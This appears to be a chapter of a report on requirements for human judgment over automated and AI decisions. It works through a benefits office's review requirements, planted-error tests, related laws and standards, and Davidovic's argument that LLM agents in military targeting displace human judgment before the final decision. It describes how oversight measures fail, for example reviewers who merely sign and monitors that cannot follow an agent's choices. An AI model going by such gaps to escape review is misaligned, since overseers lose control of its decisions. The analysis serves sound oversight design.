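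In open cases, only another person can assess the reviewer's judgment. A senior colleague can read the reviewer's reason alongside the file and ask whether a sensible reviewer could have reached that decision on those facts, even if she would have decided differently herself. Many appeal courts review discretionary decisions in much the same way. The objection is therefore right that no automatic test can measure the quality of judgment in an open case, but many of the conditions necessary for judgment can still be tested, and Cigna's process would have failed most of those tests.

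### The requirement for the benefits office

The office holds a workshop in which experienced caseworkers decide real files without being hurried. They need 15 minutes per file on average. The software is expected to propose 400 refusals a day, and the office has six reviewers with 420 minutes of review time each:

time available = 6 × 420 / 400 = 6.3 minutes per case

reviewers needed = 400 × 15 / 420 = 14.3, or 15 people

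Six reviewers can't meet the requirement, however much the screen is improved. The office has to hire nine more people or send its reviewers fewer cases. Fifteen reviewers is the bare minimum. If one is ill, the other 14 can decide only 392 cases, and a backlog starts.

Six reviewers can handle 168 cases a day. To keep their caseload below that number, the office can look at why the software proposes refusals. Suppose payslips in 240 of the 400 cases show an income well above the limit. The rule settles these cases, so if the law allows, the office can refuse them under the rule, say so in the letter and let people appeal to a reviewer. The other 160 cases take 2,400 of the 2,520 minutes available each day, which leaves 120 minutes, enough for eight appeals. If more people appeal, the office needs a seventh reviewer.

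Suppose the office decides to hire staff and keep every proposed refusal under review. In the full requirement below, a "case" is a claim that the software proposes to refuse, and a "reviewer" is a caseworker on the office's list of people authorised to both pay and refuse claims. S marks requirements for the system, and O marks those for the organisation.

| | Requirement | What it fixes | How to verify it |
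|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The system shall send a refusal letter only for a case in which a reviewer has recorded a decision to refuse. | Occasion | Test: try to send letters without a decision, singly and in batches |
| S2 | The system shall accept decisions only from reviewers. | Holder | Test: log in as someone else |
| S3 | The system shall show the claim form, the payslips and the claimant's own statement on the decision screen. | Information | Inspection of the screen |
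| S4 | The system shall show the software's ground for refusal only when the reviewer has saved her own decision and reason. | Independence | Demonstration |
| S5 | The system shall start payment within one working day of a reviewer's decision to pay. | Power | Test: decide against the software and follow the payment |
| S6 | The system shall start provisional payment on the eleventh working day of a case without a decision. | Delay | Test: leave a trial case undecided |
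| O1 | The office shall assign each reviewer at most 28 cases per 420 minutes of review time. | Time | Analysis of rosters and logs |
| O2 | The office shall list as reviewers only caseworkers who have decided 200 claims under supervision. | Competence | Inspection of staff records |
| O3 | The office shall exclude the number of claims a reviewer pays from her appraisal. | Freedom to disagree | Inspection of appraisals |
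| O4 | A senior caseworker shall compare 50 randomly drawn reasons with their files each month. | Quality of reasons | Inspection of the results |
| O5 | Reviewers shall overturn at least 90% of the wrong refusals that the office plants among real cases. | Errors caught | Test |
| O6 | Reviewers shall uphold at least 95% of the correct refusals that the office plants among real cases. | Errors added | Test |

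Suppose a claimant's adult son sleeps on the sofa four nights a week. These requirements make sure that a reviewer with the power to pay the claim reads about this and has time to think about it, but they leave the decision to the reviewer.

O1 limits the daily load instead of setting a minimum time per case, because an average of 15 minutes can include files that take 4 minutes and files that take 40. With a minimum, reviewers would wait out the time on easy files and get no extra time for hard ones. S4 hides the software's ground for refusal but not the proposal itself, since reviewers know that every case in the queue is a proposed refusal. S6 deals with the problem of blocking by default. It keeps a claimant from going without money because the office is short of staff, and it gives the office a financial reason to hire. Some benefit laws may not permit S6.

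INCOSE advises against prescribing a design without a reason. S4 prescribes a design because of automation bias, and the team should record that reason beside the requirement. Otherwise a later developer may think the extra step is pointless and remove it.

Until the new reviewers start work, the office can't meet O1 at 400 cases a day. In Tan's terms the arrangement is not ready, and the office should keep deciding claims the old way.

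### Testing with planted errors

A tester can check S1, S2 and S5 in an afternoon. She should also try the routes that ordinary users never see, such as bulk uploads, administrator accounts and the emergency procedure for outages. If a refusal letter goes out through any of them, the system fails S1.

Testing O5 takes longer. The office collects old refusals that a tribunal overturned, changes the personal details and adds four a day to the reviewers' queue, while the system prevents decisions on them from having any real effect. Tribunal cases are useful because someone with authority has already settled the answer, and many of them depended on circumstances that rules miss. After 15 working days the reviewers have seen 60 and overturned 54, which is exactly 90% and looks like a pass.

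But 60 cases are a small sample. If n is the number of planted errors and p is the share that reviewers caught, a standard formula for the 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 54 errors caught out of 60, it gives a range from about 80% to 95%. Reviewers who catch only 82% of errors could have produced this result, so the office has not shown whether the reviewers catch at least 90%.

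With 60 planted errors, reviewers would have to catch 59 to lift the lower end of the interval above 90%. Even reviewers whose true rate is 95% would do this only about one time in five. With 240 planted errors, they would pass about three times in four, but at four errors a day the test would take 60 working days. Before the test, the office should decide how sure it wants to be that the true rate is at least 90%, and add that to O5, which doesn't specify it.

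Fewer cases are enough if reviewers catch every error. Tan gives an exact formula for AI outputs that applies equally to reviewers. After k independent cases without a mistake, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Reviewers would therefore need 29 catches in a row to show a catch rate of at least 90%, and 299 in a row to show at least 99%.

Averages can mislead here too. Sixty planted errors among 15 reviewers is four each, so one reviewer who missed all of hers could account for four of the six misses. The result also covers only the kinds of error that the office planted. If they were all misread payslips, the office can't tell from the test whether reviewers would catch errors involving sons on sofas. A reviewer who pays every claim would catch all 60 errors, so the office also needs O6.

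### Why override rates prove little

Many organisations would rather count how often reviewers override the software, because the figure is already in the logs. Suppose, as before, that the software is right in a share a of cases, and that a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers. Then

override rate = c(1 − a) + s·a

If the software is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who corrects every error and leaves every correct answer alone has an override rate of 5%. A reviewer who never opens a file and overrides 5% of cases at random has the same rate, but she catches only 5% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers. If the office sets a target for overrides, more reviewers will also override at random, since that is the quickest way to meet it.

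The override rate has some use when the office knows from other evidence how often the software is wrong. Every correction requires an override, so c is at most the override rate divided by (1 − a). If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. A sudden fall in the rate is also worth investigating, although an update that improved the software could explain it.

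INCOSE distinguishes verification, checking whether the team built the system right, from validation, checking whether it built the right thing. The office could meet all twelve requirements and still treat claimants unfairly, for instance because many of them can't express their circumstances in a written statement. It would learn this from appeals and from talking to the people it refused. If tribunals keep overturning refusals that met every requirement, the office needs to rewrite the requirements, perhaps starting with the decision that reading a file is enough.

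## Human judgment in laws and governance frameworks

The benefits office could put numbers in its requirement because it knew its caseload. Legislators write for thousands of offices and for software that nobody has built yet, so they use broader terms. Some of their rules require only that a person takes part in a decision. Others require that someone can intervene, assesses the case independently, or has the final say. These demands are easy to confuse because one person can meet several of them at once. Cigna's doctors, for example, had the final say on the claims they signed but did not assess them.

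### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A lender that qualifies for either of these two exceptions can therefore let software refuse applicants and involve a human only when an applicant complains.

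Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so on a literal reading one click by an employee takes a decision outside the article. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines under which such token involvement doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a woman a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't prove that a person decided, because a score produced earlier by another company may have determined the outcome.

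The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in 2025 with looser rules, which depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement". In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that the mere presence of a human in the loop does not meet that description. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. This is only a recommendation so far, but if the government accepted it, the rule would be about independent assessment rather than presence. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available, and that the person affected can't challenge a decision effectively without knowing that AI played a part in it.

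California's 2026 law on dismissals decided by AI alone raises the same difficulty of determining how much a manager must contribute before the decision counts as hers.

### The ability to intervene under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many that people use for hiring, lending and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The provider has to build the oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

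- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Nearly all of Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. Suppose a benefits office gave one well-trained official a stop button and the power to reverse any refusal, and its software sent 400 refusals a day unless she stepped in. A regulator might find that one person can't effectively oversee so many, but the article doesn't expressly require her to open a file. It is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on such an identification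 until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. However, EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

The European Commission had earlier considered something closer to final human authority, according to the drafting history in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025). The Commission's 2020 White Paper listed several possible forms of oversight, including one in which an output would take effect only after a person had reviewed and validated it. In a 2021 planning document, the Commission wrote that AI should never be a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration or asylum, and that a physician should decide on treatment. Article 14 contains no general duty of this kind. The Commission's expert group had argued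 that the right amount of oversight depends on the use and the risk, and that intensive testing can make up for less oversight. This flexibility is reasonable for a law that covers both exam marking and insulin pumps, but it leaves design teams to decide which outputs a person must judge.

Deployers also have more time to decide. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers are still waiting for a harmonised standard to specify the duties in more detail.

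Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guideline that recommends more than the Act requires. The agency distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who can reverse actions afterwards. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends approval beforehand, even when there are many cases, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. In one example, which closely resembles the benefits office, software proposes an amount of aid for each family, and a public official examines each application and sets the final amount. The guideline doesn't specify how many officials this takes.

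AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable dose of insulin, so that the deployer can see who notices. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it for training and before the system goes live. It must work only in test environments, because AESIA fears that planted errors could cause real ones. This restriction protects patients, but it means the mode can't measure attention on an ordinary working day, as the benefits office's planted errors can.

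The AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in 2023, is the American framework that organisations most often use for AI in general. It is voluntary and leaves even more up to them. It recommends that an organisation define the roles of people and AI, document how oversight works, and have a way to override or switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. An organisation could follow all of these recommendations without having anyone judge individual cases.

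### A clinician's own assessment

American health law comes closer to requiring judgment itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software for health professionals if, among other conditions, it enables them to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. FDA guidance advises developers to explain in plain language what data and logic the software uses, and to show clinicians when patient information is missing.

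This rule applies to the product. The developer has to make independent review possible, but the software's legal status doesn't change if a physician accepts every recommendation without reading it.

The FDA used to treat software that gives one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device, partly because of automation bias. Its revised guidance of January 2026 says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares clinicians from reading lists padded with bad options. But it also means the developer decides in advance, for a whole class of patients, that only one option is appropriate. The clinician can still disagree, but she sees no alternative on the screen to compare with the recommendation.

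Several states have written rules for the situation Cigna's doctors worked in. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary, and that person must first consider the patient's history and individual circumstances. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

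Arizona's law is nearly a judgment requirement. It specifies which decision is covered and who must make it, and requires that person to judge independently. It covers only denials, so insurers can still approve claims automatically, and patients get quick payments without losing protection. A doctor who signed fifty denials at once without opening the files would clearly break the law, but it sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. Many states already required a company doctor to review medical denials while PXDX was running, so the new wording will help only if regulators inspect the logs. Most Americans with insurance through work are in plans their employers fund themselves, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules.

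### "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force

The best-known official use of "human judgment" is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the policy in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department last updated it in 2023. Its central sentence requires designers to make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

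The directive requires designers to provide an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapons must pass realistic tests, and commanders and operators must use them with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Breaking Defense notes that the deputy secretary can waive most of this review in cases of "urgent military need".

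The directive doesn't require a person to approve every target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, like a missile that homes in on a chosen ship. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets "without further operator input after activation", even if an operator can override it. A person may therefore exercise judgment mainly in deciding where, when and why to switch on an autonomous weapon.

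The American government explained the word "appropriate" in a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks. It argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, type of warfare and function, and that judgment doesn't have to mean manual control. For instance, a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile over open sea, so the captain has to decide beforehand to let the defences fire by themselves, while an officer planning a strike on a building in a city may have hours. A rule that required as much deliberation as the city strike allows would leave the ship undefended. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, gives a related reason in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that the drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology.

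Nobody can test for an appropriate level of human judgment until someone defines that level for a particular weapon and use. The directive establishes who reviews the design, but a reader outside the department can't tell what standard the reviewers apply.

This text may soon change, because President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that he also told the department to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. No new version appears to have been made public by early December 2026. If the revision replaced judgment with respect for the chain of command, the requirement would change, because a weapon can obey every order without anyone considering the particular target. *The Pentagon's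 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Noah Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them, and describes continuing disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is.

The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. People would then be able to intervene in decisions they now make themselves. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That may be current practice, but the directive doesn't guarantee it. The Senate's draft defence bill, by contrast, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels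 of human judgment". As NOTUS notes, the draft doesn't explain what that judgment would look like either.

### The UN weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts revises a draft between sessions, and the December 2025 version calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and many states prefer.

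The draft states a purpose for the phrase, which makes it somewhat less open than the American wording. The judgment and control must ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. To weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, a commander needs a fair idea of where and when the weapon will strike. Yet Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where. A requirement could therefore limit the area and time in which the weapon may operate, and a tester could check both limits.

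Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, and the conference didn't settle this. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference chose "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

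The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee vote the month before. Little changes for designers for now. The existing law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifies how much judgment a person must exercise over them.

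### Judgment displaced before the final decision

Even a binding treaty might require human judgment at the wrong stage. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that AI agents can displace it long before an officer approves a strike. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. One step, data fusion, combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture. Davidovic is concerned with agents built on large language models that would do this work.

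Such an agent makes many small choices. If radar shows a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera shows one at 38, it may conclude that both have seen the same vehicle. If a commander tells it that one of several trucks holds a hostage, it might pick out a truck because three cameras caught a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. It breaks the commander's aim into smaller goals, decides which sensors to trust and chooses when to consult a person. Its memory of earlier cases also affects its choices. If the shade of a tree once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, the agent may accept a less certain identification the next time, so two situations that look identical to the officer may lead to different recommendations.

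Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgment must be part of the explanation of why this target was struck and not another. The main explanations are usually the mission's aims and the data that identified the target. If an AI agent interprets both, she argues, an officer who approves its recommendation doesn't meet the standard. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left out his alibi. The police's omission explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed it.

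She answers three possible objections. The first is that people exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent. She replies that the agent changes its plans and memory so much in use that the developers' intentions no longer explain a particular strike. The second is that people could oversee the agent in real time. She replies that it makes too many choices too quickly, so they would need another AI tool to watch it and would then be judging that tool's reports. The third is that a person still makes the final decision. She replies that this person is reasoning about whatever the agent selected.

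The argument is persuasive about what officers need to know, but it doesn't show that they no longer judge. The prosecutor did judge the case, but on bad evidence. Commanders have always relied on analysts who filter information. But a commander can ask an analyst why she left out a report, and the analyst, unlike an agent, must answer for it. Davidovic also offers no field evidence, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have gone with such agents. Some of the displacement of judgment also depends on the agent's design. Engineers could set the points at which the agent must stop and ask in ordinary code that no language model interprets, and Davidovic recommends safeguards of this kind.

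Still, she is right that a careful final decision can't make up for bad information. NOTUS reports that the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Whatever part AI played, an officer relying on that label could have weighed the strike carefully and still been wrong.

Directive 3000.09 may not cover this problem, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. An agent that only compiles information would probably fall outside it. The Senate's wording about planning attacks with AI would apply more broadly, much as the SCHUFA judgment applied to the credit agency's score that preceded the bank's refusal.

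### What each text leaves open

| Text | Main demand | Who must meet it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Presence, in some cases only on request | The organisation that decides | How much the person must contribute |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to intervene | The provider, then the deployer | Whether anyone looks at each case |
| The same article, for remote biometric identification | Independent assessment by two people | The deployer | What each of them must examine |
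| NIST framework | Ability to intervene, voluntarily | The organisation | Which decisions need a person |
| FDA rule | Means for an independent assessment | The developer | Whether the clinician uses them |
| Arizona's insurance law | Independent assessment and final authority over denials | The medical director | Time and caseload |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgment | Designers, commanders and senior officials | Which decision, and how close to the strike |
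| UN draft | Judgment and control sufficient to obey the law | States, if they adopt it | Its legal force, and how to show compliance |

A team that has to comply with one of these texts can start with the last column.

### Do these rules legitimise systems that nobody can oversee?

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some protected officials' freedom to override the software, and some required meaningful human involvement. Green argued that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and many experiments on automation bias support this. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a government can defend flawed or controversial software by pointing to the official who supervises it. When the software fails, that official may take the blame instead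 of the people who chose it.

If Cigna's former doctors are right, the signatures there also made unreviewed denials look as if they had met state law. Writing about weapons, Davidovic likewise calls nominal human involvement "window-dressing" that distracts from better safeguards.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification and approve or reject it.

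Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price replied in effect in 2023 that catching errors is only one of the jobs people do in such systems. Someone may also be there to take responsibility, to slow a process down or to deal with the people it affects, so a reviewer who adds no accuracy may still be worth having. This fits the authority reason for requiring judgment, but it doesn't justify having a reviewer who never forms a view of the case. Legislators also need to specify which job they have in mind, and they do so in few of the texts above.

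In 2024, Johann Laux accepted that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, and concluded that institutions should plan for this. They could, for example, have several people decide together, limit how long anyone serves as an overseer, and make overseers justify their decisions. Crick likewise treats control as a property of the whole organisation rather than of an override button. Both concede much of Green's case, since a law that only requires a reviewer to be present ensures none of this. These measures also cost money, and an agency that bought software to save on staff may not want to pay for them.

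Defenders of the present rules can also point out that weak protection is better than none. Without Article 22, someone refused a loan by a lender's software might have nobody to appeal to. Green's proposal wouldn't remove that right, but it would stop an agency from treating having a human reviewer as proof that the software is safe.

His criticism is strongest where an agency relies on reviewers to catch errors. If the benefits office keeps reviewers for the authority reason instead, a poor result in the planted-error test doesn't remove that reason. But the office could no longer tell claimants that its reviewers protect them from the software's mistakes. Under Green's rule, the office would have to publish the result before adopting the software, and the city council could block its adoption.

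## Carrying the requirement into technical standards

Suppose the benefits office were in Germany and had bought its software from a firm that sells to cities across the EU. The office could put its twelve requirements into its own contract, but that would not help the firm's other customers. To reach them, the office would have to get its findings into a technical standard, a published document that specifies how to design, test or manage a product or process. Standards are voluntary, but some European standards have legal effects that give the firm a strong reason to follow them.

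### How a draft becomes a standard

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write AI standards, are private associations of the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. A standard there usually goes through five stages:

1. A national body, a committee or the European Commission proposes a standard, and the members accept the project.
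2. A working group of experts writes a committee draft. An editor answers their comments, and anyone who disagrees with an answer can ask the group to reconsider it.
3. The national bodies open the draft to a public enquiry, collect comments and vote.
4. The working group revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and their members adopt it as a national one.

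Countries had from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 to vote and comment on the draft of EN 18286, the standard on quality management for AI providers, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed because too few countries voted for it and those countries had too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and the working group planned a five-day meeting in London to deal with disputed answers. The standard has since been published, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it is the first one the Commission has recognised under the AI Act.

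If the vote had succeeded, the comments might have had less effect. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October that delayed AI standards could skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. They called this an exceptional and temporary measure to meet urgent demand. Even useful comments on a draft that passes the enquiry would then have to wait, so the benefits office would do better to reach the working group before the enquiry begins.

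### Presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, checks the result against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider then follows the standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

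Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the presumption shifts the burden of proof. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law. Gornet and Maxwell conclude that companies that want to stay competitive have little real choice.

A presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 covers the duty to have a quality management system, so a firm that follows it must still show that people can oversee its software, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. A presumption about the software also doesn't make each decision lawful. Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards can't certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to determine them. A claimant could therefore challenge an unlawful refusal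 even if the software had met every clause of the standard.

### Where a workshop's findings can enter

The office's most direct route is through DIN. Gornet and Maxwell explain that anyone can apply to join a national standards body and then ask to join a European working group, but the expert's institution pays a membership fee. In 2024, Belgian environmental, social and consumer organisations asked their government to remove this barrier at the Belgian standards body (ETUC, 2024). Sending a caseworker to meetings also takes time away from deciding claims.

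A liaison organisation could bring the findings to JTC 21 instead. Smith counted 17 organisations with partner or liaison status there, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. They can comment but not vote. In slides from a January 2026 event for committee officers, ETUC said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, that it does not have 34 experts to send to the 34 national bodies that vote, and that its right to give an opinion has "limited teeth" (CEN and CENELEC, 2026).

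Commenting during the enquiry requires the least commitment. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* invited people to read and comment on the draft human oversight standard online, and at one point showed four comments. A comment is more likely to have an effect if it proposes wording the editor can insert, such as "The provider shall state how many cases per hour each reviewer handled in its tests", rather than only stating a problem, such as "Reviewers are overloaded".

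The office could also propose a CEN Workshop Agreement. Interested organisations agree on a document in a temporary workshop, and CEN publishes it without a vote by the national bodies on its content. This is faster, but the agreement has the support only of those who took part, and it can't give a presumption of conformity because it isn't a European standard. It would suit a trial in which several benefits offices use the same planted-error test for two years and then give JTC 21 the text and their results.

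Some findings have to be introduced into standards work at the international level. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and 73% of CENELEC's come from the IEC, ISO's electrical counterpart. An office that waits for the European draft may be responding to definitions that experts at ISO or the IEC settled years earlier.

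### The European draft on human oversight

The draft standard that matters most to the office is prEN 18229-3. It contains requirements and guidance, is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and is "not specific to any particular sector", according to DIN. In February 2026, human oversight was in Part 1 of the framework, with logging and transparency. In March, the Serbian standards body registered a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS, 2026). By the summer, Part 3 covered only human oversight.

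The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows which subjects the draft deals with:

- risk scenarios, the time available to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and "overload and conflict"
- retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring, as three categories of oversight measure
- measures that the deployer carries out, and limits on the risk that remains
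- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it
- help with interpreting outputs, and training material for the "designated persons" who oversee the system
- functions to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe state
- for remote biometric identification, technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, and the independence and competence of the people who review them.

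Many of these subjects match conditions that reviewers need, and encouragingly, overload and automation bias have their own headings. But the headings don't show how strict the clauses are. The clause under "Testing for automation bias" could require a demanding experiment or only a short questionnaire, and the one under "overload" could set a fixed limit or only give a sentence of advice. The headings also don't show whether any clause outside biometric identification requires a person to judge a case before the decision takes effect.

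The German enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, and DIN sold the draft from €105.20. No result appears to be public as of early December. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists the standard as under development, and its list is recent enough to show EN 18286 as published. Until the Commission cites a final version in the Official Journal, following the draft gives a provider no presumption of conformity. The first high-risk duties are due in December 2027, which leaves about a year for the committee to finish the standard, the Commission to assess it and providers to build what it requires.

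### The international guidance

ISO and the IEC have drafted their own document, ISO/IEC 42105. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives its title as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems" and says that the enquiry ran until 16 February 2026. In standards, requirements use the word "shall" and recommendations use "should". An auditor can dispute a company's claim to meet a requirement, but a company that departs from guidance has not breached anything. An office could therefore use ISO/IEC 42105 for ideas when writing its own requirements, but would gain little by making a supplier promise to comply with it.

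It is not clear whether ISO has published the final text. DIN's entry describes a draft, as does the British entry for BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The date on the British entry, 24 November 2025, is that of the draft for comment. Publication alone would not change the text's legal position in the EU. The Commission found ISO's better-known AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management duty because the standard and the Act differ on what "risk" means and on what a management system is for.

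Another ISO project could eventually suit the benefits office better. In early 2026 national bodies were voting on whether to start ISO/IEC 25880, which would contain requirements and guidance for organisations whose staff work in teams with AI systems. Caseloads and training would be better covered there than in a standard for software providers.

### What happened to the findings of earlier workshops

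Organisations hold workshops to influence AI standards. ETUC (2025), for example, lists one meant to inform JTC 21's risk management standard. It is much harder to show that a workshop changed a standard's text than that it was held.

The best-documented attempt was a workshop held on 11 January 2023 by the AI Standards Hub, a British partnership that includes BSI and the Alan Turing Institute. People from companies, government, civil society and universities worked on definitions for two early ISO/IEC drafts, one on transparency and one on explainability. Adam Leon Smith and another expert who was writing the drafts led the session. AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records the group's proposed wording, which defined transparency as the availability to stakeholders of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and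 understandable information" about an AI system.

The Hub then invited comments online. One participant argued that "truthful" demands more than "faithful", and Smith changed the word and added a note on the debate. Another proposed that a model counts as interpretable only if an expert can fairly easily predict its outputs. Smith promised to put this view to the working group but expected the experts there to doubt that it holds in every case. A member of the working group took the workshop's revised wording to the group. The discussion doesn't record whether the group adopted any of it, so the workshop's effect on the published standards is unproven.

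In June 2022, the Commission's Joint Research Centre, CEN and CENELEC held a larger workshop on data quality, with more than 178 participants from 36 countries. *Data quality requirements for inclusive, non-biased and trustworthy AI* (Balahur, Jenet and colleagues, 2022) reports that the workshop aimed to find gaps and priorities for future standards. The report calls full representation of all stakeholders crucial, but private companies accounted for 36% of registrations and civil society for 4%. JTC 21 later produced a technical report on data quality and began drafting standards on datasets and bias. The workshop may have helped to set that agenda, but the committee would probably have taken up the subject anyway, because the AI Act has an article on data and the Commission asked for standards to support it.

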